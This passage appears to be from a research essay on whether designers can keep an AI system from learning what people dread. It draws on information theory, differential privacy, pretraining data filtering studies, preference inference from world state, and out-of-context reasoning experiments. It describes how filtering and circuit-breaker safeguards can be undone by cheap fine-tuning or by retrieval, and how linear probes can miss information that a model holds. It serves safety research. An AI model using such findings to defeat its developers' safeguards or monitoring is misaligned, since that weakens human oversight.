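The data are the same in both cases, and only F has changed. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes more generally that a representation can hold a lot of information about something in such a highly nonlinear form that a limited predictor can use little of it. A designer who checks a model for a forbidden distinction with a linear test, or erases only what a linear test can find, may therefore be wrongly reassured by a result of zero when the model still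 holds the distinction in full.

### How computation makes information usable

In Shannon's theory, no computation on X can increase its mutual information with Y. This rule is called the data processing inequality. For example, a summary of a book can't contain more information about the book's subject than the book does.

Usable information doesn't obey this rule. If the linear predictor receives the product of A and B as a third input, it can compute Y as A + B − 2AB and extract the whole bit. The product adds no evidence, since it is computed entirely from A and B. Xu and colleagues give the example of decrypting a message, which adds nothing to its Shannon information but makes it far more useful to a person or a language program. They argue that neural networks do something similar when they turn a photograph's pixels into features that a simple classifier can use to identify what the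 photograph shows.

A learner can therefore get more out of its data just by computing for longer. A language model that writes out intermediate steps before it answers can carry out longer computations than the same model answering at once, so its F is larger although its weights and training data are the same. Designers who test only its immediate answers can easily underestimate what it can infer.

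Some computations are much easier in one direction than in the other. For example, multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, but recovering them from the product is very hard. Modern cryptography relies on the unproven assumption that such one-way functions exist. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu et al., 2026) uses this assumption to build a theory of what a reader with limited computing time can learn from data.

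In this theory, the reader can use any program that can assign probabilities to the data within a time limit T. The best program minimises its own length plus the number of bits needed to encode the data with its predictions. Its length is the data's epiplexity (short for epistemic complexity), which measures how much structure the reader can learn. The number of bits still needed to encode the data is the time-bounded entropy, which measures how much the reader can only treat as noise.

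A pseudorandom generator can stretch a secret 256-bit seed into a string of a million bits. By Shannon's measure the string holds at most 256 bits of information, because the seed determines all of it. But Finzi and colleagues prove that, for any efficient reader without the seed, the output of a secure generator has nearly the maximum time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity. To such a reader the string looks like a series of coin tosses, with no pattern to learn. So in theory, data can contain a pattern that a learner lacks the computing power to find.

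Another experiment tested what happens when facts are removed from the data but their consequences remain. It used a row of 32 cells, each on or off, and a fixed rule, Rule 30, that updates each cell according to its own state and its neighbours'. A language model saw the starting row with the first h cells missing and had to predict, cell by cell, the row after four updates. It learned to make the best possible predictions, but the computing power this took grew exponentially with h. That fits a strategy of trying every combination of states for the missing cells and discarding those that the visible results contradict. With 10 cells missing there are 1,024 combinations, and with 20 there are about a million.

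In another experiment, withholding facts offered much less protection. Finzi and colleagues generated a sequence of 512 symbols from a table of probabilities for which of eight symbols would come next. They gave the model the table with some entries missing, followed by the sequence. The model learned to use the entries it had and to estimate the others from how often each symbol followed another in the sequence. Its final error matched the theoretical best for combining the two methods.

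What people dread is probably much more like the missing entries than the missing cells. People write about their fear of pain without scrambling it, and it shows up often and repeatedly in what they avoid, complain about and pay to prevent. A learner can estimate that fear from these patterns without trying every possibility.

Training to predict text also rewards this kind of inference. Finzi and colleagues quote Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, on a murder mystery that eventually names the criminal. To predict the name, a model must work out who did it from the evidence. The author doesn't have to, because she can choose the murderer first and plant the clues afterwards. A novelist can also give a character a fear of ending up like his father and never mention it, and a model will predict the character's choices better if it infers that fear.

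More computing power usually lets a model extract more structure, but Finzi and colleagues found an exception. They trained models to predict the result of many updates under Rule 54, a cellular automaton that produces patterns that travel and collide. With limited computing power, the best model predicted the final row directly, probably by learning the patterns and how they interact. Above a certain threshold, a model that worked through the intermediate steps suddenly did better, with much less information in its weights, probably because it had learned the simple rule and applied it repeatedly. They consider this unusual for natural data. Still, a designer who finds no trace of a distinction in a model's weights can't conclude that the model is unable to derive it.

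Epiplexity measures how much structure a model can extract, but not whether any of that structure concerns fates worse than death. Usable information can measure that, at least in principle, because its definition includes a particular Y. The difficulty is choosing F. In fairness research, developers try to produce descriptions of people from which a neural network can't recover a sensitive attribute such as race or sex. Xu and colleagues tested such descriptions on three standard datasets. The descriptions hid the attribute well from the type of network they had been trained against, but leaked it to other types.

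### What the reader already knows

In the two-bit example, B is useless to a reader who doesn't have A. Whether data reveal a secret therefore depends on what else the reader knows as well as on computing power. Privacy researchers came across the same problem with databases.

In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed that access to a statistical database should not let anyone learn anything about a person that they couldn't learn without it. Cynthia Dwork (2006), in *Differential Privacy*, showed that no useful database can guarantee this if readers may have outside knowledge. In her example, a person's exact height is sensitive, and a database gives the average heights of women of different nationalities. Somebody who knows that Terry Gross, an American radio presenter, is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman can look up the average and work out Gross's height, even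 if Gross isn't in the database. Without the database, they would know relatively little about her height.

The general proof, joint work with Moni Naor, uses the same trick as the two bits. Suppose the database gives its readers useful answers that they couldn't have predicted. Somebody who knows those answers can extract from them a string of random-looking bits, r, the same length as the secret, y. They then compare r and y bit by bit, writing 1 where the bits differ and 0 where they match, and tell the reader the result. By itself, this result looks like a series of coin tosses. But a reader who gets the answers from the database can reconstruct r and use it to recover y.

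*On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases* (Dwork and Naor, 2010) uses error-tolerant codes to extend the proof to databases that add noise to their answers. A database could defeat the attack by giving only answers that readers could have predicted, but then it would be useless. Limits on the attacker's computing power don't prevent the attack either, because it takes little computation for anyone who can find the secret in the database to begin with.

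Dwork contrasts this with encryption, which can keep a message from an eavesdropper because only the intended recipient has the key. With a database, the intended recipient and the eavesdropper are the same person. An AI system that should learn what helps people but not what they dread is in a similar position, because the system that must be taught the first is also the one that must be kept from learning the second.

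The theorem shows only that for each useful database some piece of outside knowledge would give a secret away, not that any actual reader has that knowledge. Dwork and Naor call their adversary "arguably contrived". A language model has been trained on many sentences like the one about Terry Gross, so it may well have such knowledge, but the theorem doesn't prove that it does.

Dwork's alternative, differential privacy, gives up on preventing disclosure altogether and limits how much any one person's data can contribute to it. Let D₁ and D₂ be two databases that are identical except that one includes a person the other leaves out, and let K be a procedure that answers questions with some random noise. K is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible answers,

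P(K(D₁) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(K(D₂) is in S)

With ε at 0.1, including or omitting a person's data makes any answer at most about 10.5 per cent more likely. An insurer consulting the database would therefore treat that person much the same way whether or not their data were in it.

This promise is sensible for somebody deciding whether to take part in a survey, but it can't hide a fact about people in general. Suppose 7,000 of 10,000 people surveyed say they would rather die than live in a certain condition. To count them with ε at 0.1, the standard method adds noise that averages about 10 in size. The published number might be 6,991 or 7,012, and either shows that most of them would rather die. The promise is also weaker for groups, because the limit on the change in probability is e^ε raised to the power of the number of members. For 100 people the limit is a factor of about 22,000, which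 gives the group almost no protection.

Dwork intends this, because a statistical database is meant to reveal facts about large groups. The method might help designers who only wanted to stop a system from using one survey respondent's answers to learn what that person privately dreads. But Yudkowsky worries about knowledge that almost everybody shares, so leaving out any one person barely changes the evidence for it.

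### Could a mathematician not know about 333?

Outside knowledge also causes trouble when designers try to remove a forbidden belief that a system already holds. Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson (1985), in *On the Logic of Theory Change*, set out what has become the standard account of how a rational reasoner gives up a belief, an operation called contraction. In their account, a reasoner believes everything that follows from its beliefs. To give up one belief, it must therefore also give up enough others that the rest no longer imply it, while keeping as much as possible.

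Suppose a system believes the following about patients with a certain condition.

- The form they signed refuses a ventilator.
- Without a ventilator, they will die.
- They know this, and they chose what they prefer.

It follows that these patients prefer death to living on a ventilator in that condition. To stop believing this, the system has to give up at least one of the three beliefs, which makes it worse at reading forms, at medicine or at understanding patients. Logic doesn't determine which to give up, so the designers have to decide what they can most easily do without. If the same conclusion also follows from a hospice guideline and from the patients' letters, the system has to give up at least one premise of each of those arguments too.

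In the Arbital page *Epistemic exclusion*, Yudkowsky (2015) discusses AI systems that would not model some part of reality. He asks how anyone could build a really good mathematician that never knew or cared whether 333 is prime. It isn't prime (333 = 3 × 111), and the mathematician might discover this by adding up the digits, because a number whose digits add up to a multiple of 9 is divisible by 9. Banning that method for 333 wouldn't be enough, because someone might ask the mathematician to calculate 3 × (100 + 10 + 1), which also shows that 333 is divisible by 3.

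The gap could also reveal the answer. A mathematician who knew that there are 68 primes below 340, and could list all 68 without checking 333, would know that 333 isn't prime. Because the answer follows from the ordinary rules of arithmetic, a perfectly logical reasoner could lose it only by giving up some of those rules, and would then get other sums wrong.

Yudkowsky expects something similar with physical facts. He suspects that if designers wanted an AI to predict everything except the contents of a basement, many simple solutions would lead it to build something that wasn't technically a model of the basement but played the same role. The AI would need this to predict, for example, what the owner will carry upstairs. Similarly, an AI that has to predict how people behave around pain and danger could end up with a substitute for a model of what they dread.

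### How long a secret can last

Practical secrecy is still possible. The 1985 theory describes a reasoner that believes every consequence of its beliefs, and no real system does. A mathematician who knows all the rules of arithmetic can still fail to find the two prime factors of a 600-digit number, although the rules determine them. Dwork and Naor say that their result is no reason to abandon work on limiting disclosure. Yudkowsky also grants that a good enough exclusion would serve most practical purposes, without the AI having to predict everything else perfectly while knowing nothing about the excluded part.

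Whether an exclusion is good enough depends partly on the kind of secret. An encryption key is hard to guess because there are so many possible keys and because, in a well-designed system, a nearly correct key is no better than any other wrong one. Knowledge of what people dread has neither advantage: whether people would rather die than be tortured without end is a yes-or-no question, and someone who knew very little about people could guess the answer. Dwork and Naor's theorem only covers secrets that are hard to guess without the database, which this answer hardly is.

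A complete ranking of many outcomes is harder to guess. There are about 2.4 billion billion ways to order 20 outcomes, so specifying one ordering takes about 61 bits. But a learner can work out a ranking one comparison at a time and benefit from each one it gets right, whereas a codebreaker with half the key may still be unable to read any of the message. Details that people differ on or seldom write about could more plausibly be kept secret than the broad fact that some fates are worse than death.

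Designers can try to measure how well they have hidden something by training predictors with and without the data in question and comparing their errors. Xu and colleagues show that usable information can be estimated this way from a sample, with an error that typically halves when the number of examples quadruples, as long as the family of predictors F isn't too complex. The method therefore works best for weak families of predictors, but designers worry most about powerful learners. Even if the tests find nothing, designers may have missed the right predictor within F, or the next model may be able to use the information because it has a larger F.

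## Leaving the evidence out of the training data

Designers who can't predict what a learner could infer can try to limit the evidence it sees. Data filtering does this by removing documents or passages on a subject before pretraining begins. Developers already filter routinely for other reasons. For example, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing sexual material and personal data from a new language model's pretraining text.

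The most careful experiments concern technical knowledge that could help someone build a weapon, or harmless stand-ins for it. This knowledge appears in a fairly small set of documents, which makes it easier to leave out. Evidence of what people dread appears in far more of their writing, so trying to leave it out would probably work less well.

### From a subject to a filter

Designers first define the subject to leave out, in enough detail for people to agree on which documents belong to it. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, targeted harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, chose ordinary medicine instead, because they couldn't afford models large enough to show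 dangerous abilities. They wanted their models to learn biology, the subject closest to medicine, without learning medicine itself.

A classifier then scores every document for how likely it is to belong to the subject. It must use little computation per document, because pretraining collections contain hundreds of millions of documents. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) used a two-stage filter to target biology that serves as a proxy for knowledge of biological weapons. A language model compiled a list of characteristic terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. Any document containing at least two of these terms went on to a small classifier, which was used to check whether it actually concerned the subject. About 92 per cent of the documents did not reach the classifier, and the filtering used less than 1 per cent as much computation as the training.

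Next, designers choose a threshold and remove everything that scores above it. Suppose a collection of a million documents includes 10,000 on the forbidden subject.

| Threshold | Forbidden documents removed | Forbidden documents missed | Harmless documents removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7,000 | 3,000 | 2,000 |
| 0.5 | 9,000 | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| 0.1 | 9,900 | 100 | 150,000 |

Forbidden documents that the filter misses are false negatives, and harmless documents that it removes are false positives. The classifier gives some harmless documents higher scores for suspicion than some forbidden ones, so no threshold separates the two groups completely. Lowering the threshold reduces false negatives but increases false positives, and only a better classifier can reduce both.

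Even a few false negatives can weaken a filter considerably. Rathi and Radford deliberately flipped some of their classifier's labels and found that when errors were rare, even a small increase made filtering much less effective. They also recall that GPT-2 learned some basic French from occasional French quotations in English documents. A designer with a poor classifier can compensate by setting a low threshold for removing text, since a large enough model can still learn the neighbouring subjects from the text that remains. But in their experiments, the more aggressive filters also made the models worse at everything else.

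Finally, designers train one model on the filtered text and another on the full text, and test both on the removed subject, on its neighbours and on unrelated tasks. Testing the classifier alone isn't enough. Chen and colleagues tried six kinds of classifier on artificial documents, and the best scored 0.96 on a scale that counts both missed and wrongly flagged documents, where 1 is perfect. But when they added it as a second step in the real filter, the trained model answered harmful questions slightly better than a model trained on unfiltered text. They suspect that the artificial documents were too unlike real ones.

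### How much the models lost

Chen and colleagues chose a classifier that came second in the test but needed less compute. Filtering with it reduced their model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the harmful subjects from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent. Guessing gives 25 per cent, so the filter removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing. Scores on general knowledge, prose, code, mathematics and ordinary science showed no significant drop. Chen and colleagues describe the model only as medium-sized and don't report how much text they removed.

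O'Brien and colleagues got a larger effect. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens (words or fragments of words). Their strongest filter dropped every document that the list of terms flagged, with no further check. This removed 8.42 per cent of the documents in the main part of pretraining and 9.36 per cent in the final phase, which used more specialised and instructive text. When the resulting model had to judge each possible answer separately, it did no better than chance on the removed subject. Tests of general knowledge and common sense showed no decline, although O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that removing so much text could have effects that standard tests miss.

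The filtered models were also slow to learn the removed subject. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned them on up to 305 million tokens about it. The models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models whose knowledge the researchers had tried to suppress after pretraining. That resistance is impressive only relative to the alternatives. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill et al., 2026) estimates that one such fine-tuning run costs about 50 dollars in computing time for somebody who already has the right texts.

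Removing whole documents also discards harmless text. An article about growing vegetables without soil may contain a single sentence about food poisoning, and a document filter has to keep or drop the whole article. Rathi and Radford therefore scored each token separately, using the words before and after it, because the meaning of a word like "virus" depends on whether the text is about medicine or computers. In one version they left the medical tokens in the text but didn't train the model to predict them. In another they also replaced those tokens with a blank marker. For the same loss of medical ability, models kept more of their ability in biology with token filtering than with document filtering.

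Rathi and Radford express the loss as an equivalent reduction in training computation. After training with medical tokens blanked out, their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. With document filtering, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. Both kinds of filtering left the model close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions, and one filtered model wrote that bone cysts are "a type of bacteria".

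Later in 2026, Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went a step further by also using the removed documents in training. They trained models with 113 million to 1 billion parameters and filtered out the most medical documents, which made up 20 per cent of all tokens. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed text. Their largest model then had to be trained on 2.09 million tokens of medical papers to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. Even 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01 per cent of the model's pretraining text.

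This technique would be an awkward way to hide what people dread, because it trains the model on the documents that designers most want to keep from it, with the sign of the training signal reversed. If a bug removed the reversal, the model would learn from those documents as usual.

### Larger models and the removed subject

Filtering seems at first to have more effect on larger models, whereas most attempts to keep something from a learner get harder as the learner becomes more capable. Rathi and Radford found that the effect of filtering grew steadily from models with 61 million parameters to those with 1.8 billion. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) reports the same trend from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Maiwald and colleagues found it in models trained on protein sequences instead of text. They removed viral proteins from the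 training data of models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, and the effect on viral proteins grew with model size while performance on other proteins hardly changed.

These figures all compare a filtered model with an unfiltered one of the same size. Maiwald and colleagues explain that the gap widened because the unfiltered models improved faster. One of their tests measured how well a model's predictions about mutations in viral proteins agreed with laboratory results. From the smallest model to the largest, the correlation rose by 0.196 without filtering and by 0.071 with it. So the largest filtered model was better at the removed subject than the smallest filtered model, even though it was further behind the unfiltered model of its size.

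A developer worried about misuse may reasonably care about the gap, which shows how much help the filter withholds from a user. But designers who want to keep a system from knowing what people dread care about how much it knows, which increased with size.

The models in these experiments are also small compared with the leading ones. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous ability from the few examples the filter misses. There is little evidence from larger models. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, mention one study that found filtering ineffective for gpt-oss, a family of models whose weights OpenAI has published. They add that developers seldom publish how much they filtered, so it is hard to tell why filtering works in some cases and not in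 others.

### Reading the answer on the job

Filtering removes information from a model's training data, but a prompt can still supply it. To test the effect of this, O'Brien and colleagues had another language model write multiple-choice questions about the abstracts of 1,000 biology papers. The questions were meant to be ones that experts could already answer, but that other people would find hard without the abstract and trivial with it. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract, because they could use facts from it that they hadn't learned in training.

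Circuit breaking, another safeguard, did better on this test. Developers apply it after pretraining to scramble a model's internal processing of chosen subjects. The treated models failed even when the answer was in the text they were given. But no combination of safeguards withstood an attacker who first fine-tuned the model on the subject and then also supplied the abstract.

A model with a search tool can find the paper itself, without anyone supplying the abstract. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that online retrieval limits what any measure taken during training can guarantee. O'Brien and colleagues are somewhat reassured because a person with the same search tool could look up the harmful information directly, so the model would add little.

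That is a fair point about misuse, where the danger is what a person learns from the model, but it doesn't help designers who are worried about what the model itself has learned.

A woman might ask an assistant to help arrange her father's care. If the assistant can search, it will probably find forms for refusing treatment within seconds, and if it can't, she may paste in the one her father signed. Designers could run their classifier on everything the assistant reads, but the classifier would then have to be right thousands of times a day instead of once before training. The pages it wrongly flagged would also be the ones she most needs help with.

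Information in a prompt does not last as long as information in the weights. The system loses the care form when the conversation ends unless it keeps notes, but many assistants do, and a developer who later trains on conversations would move the information into the weights. Rathi and Radford see another remaining advantage in that a model without background knowledge has to reason about the subject at length in its written working, which gives monitoring software more to examine. In the case of the care form, though, the software would be looking for signs that the assistant had understood the father's wishes.

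### What people dread is almost everywhere

A text can suggest that some things are worse than death without being mainly about that. A newspaper reports that the victims of a crash mercifully died at once, a vet's website explains when it is kinder to put a dog to sleep, and a soldier in a war novel saves his last bullet for himself. A document filter would have to remove a great deal of news, fiction and medical advice to catch such passages. A token filter could blank out "mercifully", but the same evidence might remain in the next sentence, where the families are relieved to hear that the deaths were quick.

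Choosing text for children wouldn't avoid the problem. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) used a dictionary of emotional words to score several training collections for fear, sadness, anger and disgust, and for pleasanter emotions. The balance was much the same in all of them, including one oriented towards children. On most of the topics studied, sentences in that collection were more negative than those in the training text of BERT, an early language model. These word counts show that there is no obvious source of text without fear in it, though they don't show whether a text ranks one bad outcome below another.

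Filtering can be precise when data about one subject reveals little about another. When Maiwald and colleagues removed only some families of viruses from the training data, the models got worse mainly at those families, because examples from other families were a poor substitute. Fears are more closely related, so a learner that knows people are terrified of burning and drowning can make a good guess at how they feel about being buried alive.

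Two experiments on ordinary text suggest that filtering out the text that supports a set of facts may only slightly reduce a model's accuracy on them. *Under the Influence* (2026) reports on models trained without such text. Their accuracy on the facts fell by only 3.7 percentage points for one collection of text and 3.2 for Wikipedia. Of 3,221 facts that Wikipedia supported, the model trained on the full text answered only 261 correctly that the filtered model got wrong. The questions were multiple-choice, so loose associations may have been enough to answer some of them.

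Roland and colleagues removed themes, including deadlines and time limits, from a collection of two million children's stories and trained a small, 26-million-parameter model on the rest. The filtered model still predicted stories about deadlines as well as an unfiltered model did after 65 per cent of its training. Presumably the other stories contain enough hurrying and waiting to teach most of what a deadline is. The equivalent figure for Rathi and Radford's largest model was about 3 per cent for medicine after document filtering, but that model was nearly 70 times as large, so the comparison is very rough.

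O'Brien and colleagues suspect the difference arises because filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small subset of documents, but not for propensities such as writing toxic text, which a model can show without any particular knowledge. They tested models from *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025), whose training data had been filtered to remove unsafe web text in general, and found that filtering didn't consistently make those models harder to fine-tune into bad behaviour. Casper and colleagues make a similar distinction in their review, as does the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which describes filtering as more effective for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviours.

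What people dread only partly fits that distinction. It counts as knowledge, since a system can be right or wrong about it, but it doesn't come from a small subset of documents. If the difficulty of filtering depends on the number of documents, what people dread should be about as hard to filter out as toxicity.

No published experiment seems to have removed the text that shows which outcomes people rank below death, trained a model on the rest and tested whether it could still identify those outcomes. An experiment with simple stories, like the one on deadlines, would be a feasible start. Each story would need labels for the preferences it implies as well as for its subject, and labellers would miss many of those preferences. When Roland and colleagues labelled only part of the unwanted text, filtering did far worse than their own method, which steers what a model learns about a subject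 into a removable part of the network.

Rathi and Radford found something more encouraging when they trained simple classifiers on the internal representations of their filtered models. The classifiers could tell medical tokens from other tokens almost as well as with an unfiltered model, but they had trouble telling neurology from infectious disease. Filtering had left the models able to recognise medicine but much less able to draw distinctions within it. A similar effect would help a designer who wants a system to treat death and everything worse as one undivided category.

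But Rathi and Radford think the models were mainly separating words they had trained on from words they hadn't. To get the same effect here, designers would have to make death and suffering unfamiliar to the model by removing nearly everything people write about them. A model trained on what was left would know little about medicine, history or law. Removing text that looks worthless could also do harm. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) notes that removing toxic text makes models worse at recognising toxicity, and *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026), which studies quality filters, finds that with enough computation it can be best not to filter at all.

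Even a perfect filter would not guarantee that a model won't learn what the removed documents teach. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) proves that a model trained only on safe data has no mutual information with a separately drawn set of harmful documents, but it also points out that safe data can still support the harmful task. A model that has never seen a particular hospice guideline contains nothing copied from it, but may have learned the same things from many other sources.

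### Starting from a world without people

The most thorough filter would remove all human text. Designers would instead train the system in a simulated world, where it would learn by acting and seeing what happened. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go in roughly this way, starting from the rules and playing against itself, and came to play them better than any person. Its games contain no evidence about people's attitude to torture, so no amount of computing power could have extracted that attitude from them.

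AlphaZero also can't follow instructions. To be generally useful, a system trained in a simulated world would have to learn from people's judgements of its work what they want. Those judgements would also reveal what people don't want, even if the system had not been trained on any human writing.

Designers might try to teach the social part inside the simulation, using invented characters who speak and have preferences. If the characters fear pain more than a quick death, the system learns that distinction from them instead of from people. If they don't, it learns to work with minds unlike ours and is likely to make serious mistakes when it deals with real patients or prisoners.

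The simulation also has to make the system good at learning from unfamiliar surroundings, or the system would be useless outside it. Once outside, the system would at first know nothing about what people dread, but it would see them buy painkillers, install smoke alarms and ask their doctors how long the pain will last. Designers could prevent this by confining it to problems that don't involve people, such as proving theorems or designing circuits. In most other jobs, it would probably soon learn what people dread.

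## Working out what was left out

A system can learn what people avoid from the state in which they have left a room, without reading what they write or watching them. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) describes a household robot whose owner, Alice, tells it to go to a purple door but forgets to mention a vase on the shortest route. Alice had been walking around the room for some time before the robot arrived, and the vase is still whole. If she didn't mind breaking it, she would probably have knocked it over by now, so the robot can conclude that she does mind.

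### What an unbroken vase gives away

This kind of evidence builds up quickly. Suppose Alice can cross the room by ten equally short routes, and four of them would break the vase. If she doesn't care about it, she picks a route at random, and the vase has a 60 per cent chance of surviving each crossing. Its chance of surviving ten crossings is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6 per cent. If she cares a lot, that chance is close to 100 per cent. A robot that started with even odds and finds the vase intact after ten crossings should be about 99.4 per cent sure that she cares.

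Shah and colleagues wrote an algorithm that does this for many features of a room at once. It describes each state s by numbers f₁(s), f₂(s) and so on, such as how many vases are broken, and treats Alice's reward as a weighted sum:

r(s) = θ₁f₁(s) + θ₂f₂(s) + …

The robot has to find the weights θ. It assumes noisy rationality, so Alice usually takes the better action but not always. For any guess at θ, it can then work out how probable each possible past was and add up the probabilities of all the pasts that end in s₀, the state it finds on arrival:

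P(s₀ | θ) = the sum of P(past | θ) over every past that ends in s₀

The algorithm adjusts θ in small steps to maximize this sum. The robot then acts on a combination of the inferred reward and its explicit instructions.

In small simulated worlds, the robot walked around the vase and avoided stepping on a toy train. In another world it had no instructions, but it found two apples in a basket near some apple trees and went on harvesting. In a third, one of two batteries was missing and the train was still running, so the robot inferred that Alice wanted the train to run and put in the other battery. It also inferred that she disliked having batteries around, which explains a missing battery almost as well. Two rival methods that penalise change in general kept the vase safe, but neither harvested the apples, and neither replaced the battery when the instructions didn't mention the train.

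The robot did break a vase that stood far from any route Alice would have taken, because that vase would have survived whether or not she cared about it. When the robot didn't know where Alice had started, it also considered pasts in which she would have had to pass the vase, so it avoided breaking it.

A room therefore reveals most about the harms its occupants had a chance to cause or prevent. An ordinary home contains plenty of evidence about burns and falls and very little about torture. To learn that people rank something below death, the robot would need traces of a choice between the two, which are rarer. A cyanide pill sewn into a spy's coat suggests that somebody considered capture worse than dying, but only a learner that already knows a good deal about poisons and spies could infer this.

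The robot in these experiments has to assume how long Alice has been acting in the room. When it assumed too long a time, it became worse at inferring the tasks she wanted done, because someone who has collected only two apples in a hundred steps can't care much about apples. But it still inferred correctly what to avoid, because a vase that is intact after a hundred steps is even better evidence than one that is intact after ten. This result is awkward for designers who want a system to learn what people like but not what they dislike.

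The method misses preferences for things people didn't bring about, such as oxygen in the atmosphere. It also gives the robot a great deal of help, including exact knowledge of how the world works and a hand-picked list of features. Designers could hide an aversion to broken vases from a learner this simple by leaving out the feature needed to represent it, but more capable learners build their own features. The follow-up, *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (2021), replaces the sum over every possible past with a simulation that runs backwards in time from the observed state. It cautions that the state of the environment can't completely replace other information about the reward.

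### A city known only by its distances

A language model can make similar inferences from text. In out-of-context inference, it draws a conclusion from facts scattered across its training data, none of which appear in the prompt. Filtering might not prevent this, because no single document contains the conclusion.

In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, OpenAI models from 2022 and 2023, to test whether models could do this. In one task, each training example gave the distance or direction between a known city and a hidden city with a code name. One example put "City 50337" 16,900 kilometres from Sydney. A single distance narrows a place to a circle on the globe, and a few more leave only one point. The researchers used only known cities at least 2,000 kilometres from the hidden one, so that the model couldn't just pick a near neighbour. They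 also added noise to the distances so that it couldn't match them to memorised figures.

None of the examples identified City 50337 as Paris. Yet after about 5,000 examples for each of five hidden cities, GPT-3.5 named the right city 56 per cent of the time on average. When asked to pick a common food in the hidden city, it gave the right answer an average probability of 57 per cent, even though the wrong answers came from neighbouring countries. It did both without writing out any reasoning.

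The other four tasks hid different kinds of facts. The table gives the results for GPT-3.5.

| Task | What the training examples showed | What the model had to infer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | Distances and directions from a code-named place | Which city it was | Named the city 56% of the time |
| Coins | Single tosses of a named coin | How often it landed heads | Low accuracy, but better than chance |
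| Functions | Inputs and outputs of functions with random names | The formula | Stated most of the simple ones |
| Mixture of functions | Inputs and outputs of two functions without names | Which two functions they were | Poor, but better than chance |
| Parity | Whether sums of hidden 0s and 1s were odd or even | Each hidden value | Gave the right value 80% probability |

The parity task resembles the earlier example of two coin tosses and a third bit that depends on both. Suppose A, B and C are bits, and A + B, B + C and A + B + C are all odd. None of these facts alone gives the value of A, B or C. But the first and last together mean that C is 0. Then B must be 1 because B + C is odd, and A must be 0 because A + B is odd. GPT-3.5 mostly recovered such values even though each fact was in a separate training example.

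The coin experiment is probably closer to the way people reveal what they dread. A single toss provides almost no information about a coin's bias, and it takes at least 122 tosses to tell with 90 per cent confidence whether a coin lands heads 70 or 80 per cent of the time. The models rarely stated the exact figure, but the researchers could tell which coin a model had trained on from the probability it gave to the answer "0.8". This worked for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models. Similarly, one complaint about a toothache reveals little about how people rank pain, but a large body of text contains many such complaints.

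Treutlein and colleagues also put up to 200 of the examples in the prompt instead of training on them. GPT-3.5, which again couldn't write out its reasoning, did worse on every task than it had after training, and essentially failed on locations, coins and parity. It therefore seems to have drawn its conclusions during training, not when it was asked the question. *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs*, an introduction to the subject, suggests that part of the reasoning may happen during training, as the model finds a way to compress the data. Designers who paste their filtered documents into a prompt and ask a model what they imply could miss something the model would learn if it were trained on them.

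The ability was unreliable, though. Results varied with the training run and the wording of the question, and the models struggled with formulas that both multiply and add. The researchers had also built their datasets for the purpose, with thousands of similar examples about a few hidden facts, whereas pretraining data mix relevant clues with vast amounts of other text. In 2024 they thought the models of the time were unlikely to manage the far more complex inferences that would matter for safety, but they added that the variety of pretraining data might help models make such inferences.

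### Two new facts that don't add up

Other experiments found almost no out-of-context inference. In *Large Language Models are Limited in Out-of-Context Knowledge Reasoning*, Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024) invented people with names like XenoGlimmer and BlissfulHarbor and gave them birth years between 1991 and 2010. They fine-tuned models on some facts about these people until the models could recite more than 90 per cent of them, then asked about other facts that followed from two of the trained ones. For example, XenoGlimmer's birth year follows from the facts that BlissfulHarbor was born in 2010 and that XenoGlimmer was born in the same year.

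The table gives the percentage of correct answers from Llama 2, an open model with 13 billion parameters.

| What the model had to combine | Guessing | Facts learned in training | Facts in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two birth years, to say whether they match | 50 | 50.8 | 100 |
| A birth year and a "same year" link, to give the other person's birth year | 5 | 5.0 | 100 |
| Two "same year" links, to say whether a third holds | 50 | 50.5 | 89.3 |

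The model could evidently do the reasoning when given the facts, but it didn't do it with facts it had only learned in training. Placing both facts next to each other in the training text raised the scores by at most 2 points. Adding 10,000 examples of the right kind of inference raised the scores to 56, 7.5 and 59.5 per cent.

Hu and colleagues then taught the model to write down the facts it needed before answering. It could compare two birth years correctly 93.5 per cent of the time, but its accuracy on the other two tasks stayed close to guessing because it never recalled who shared a birth year with whom. The researchers connect this with the reversal curse, a known weakness in which a model that has learned that A is B fails to infer that B is A.

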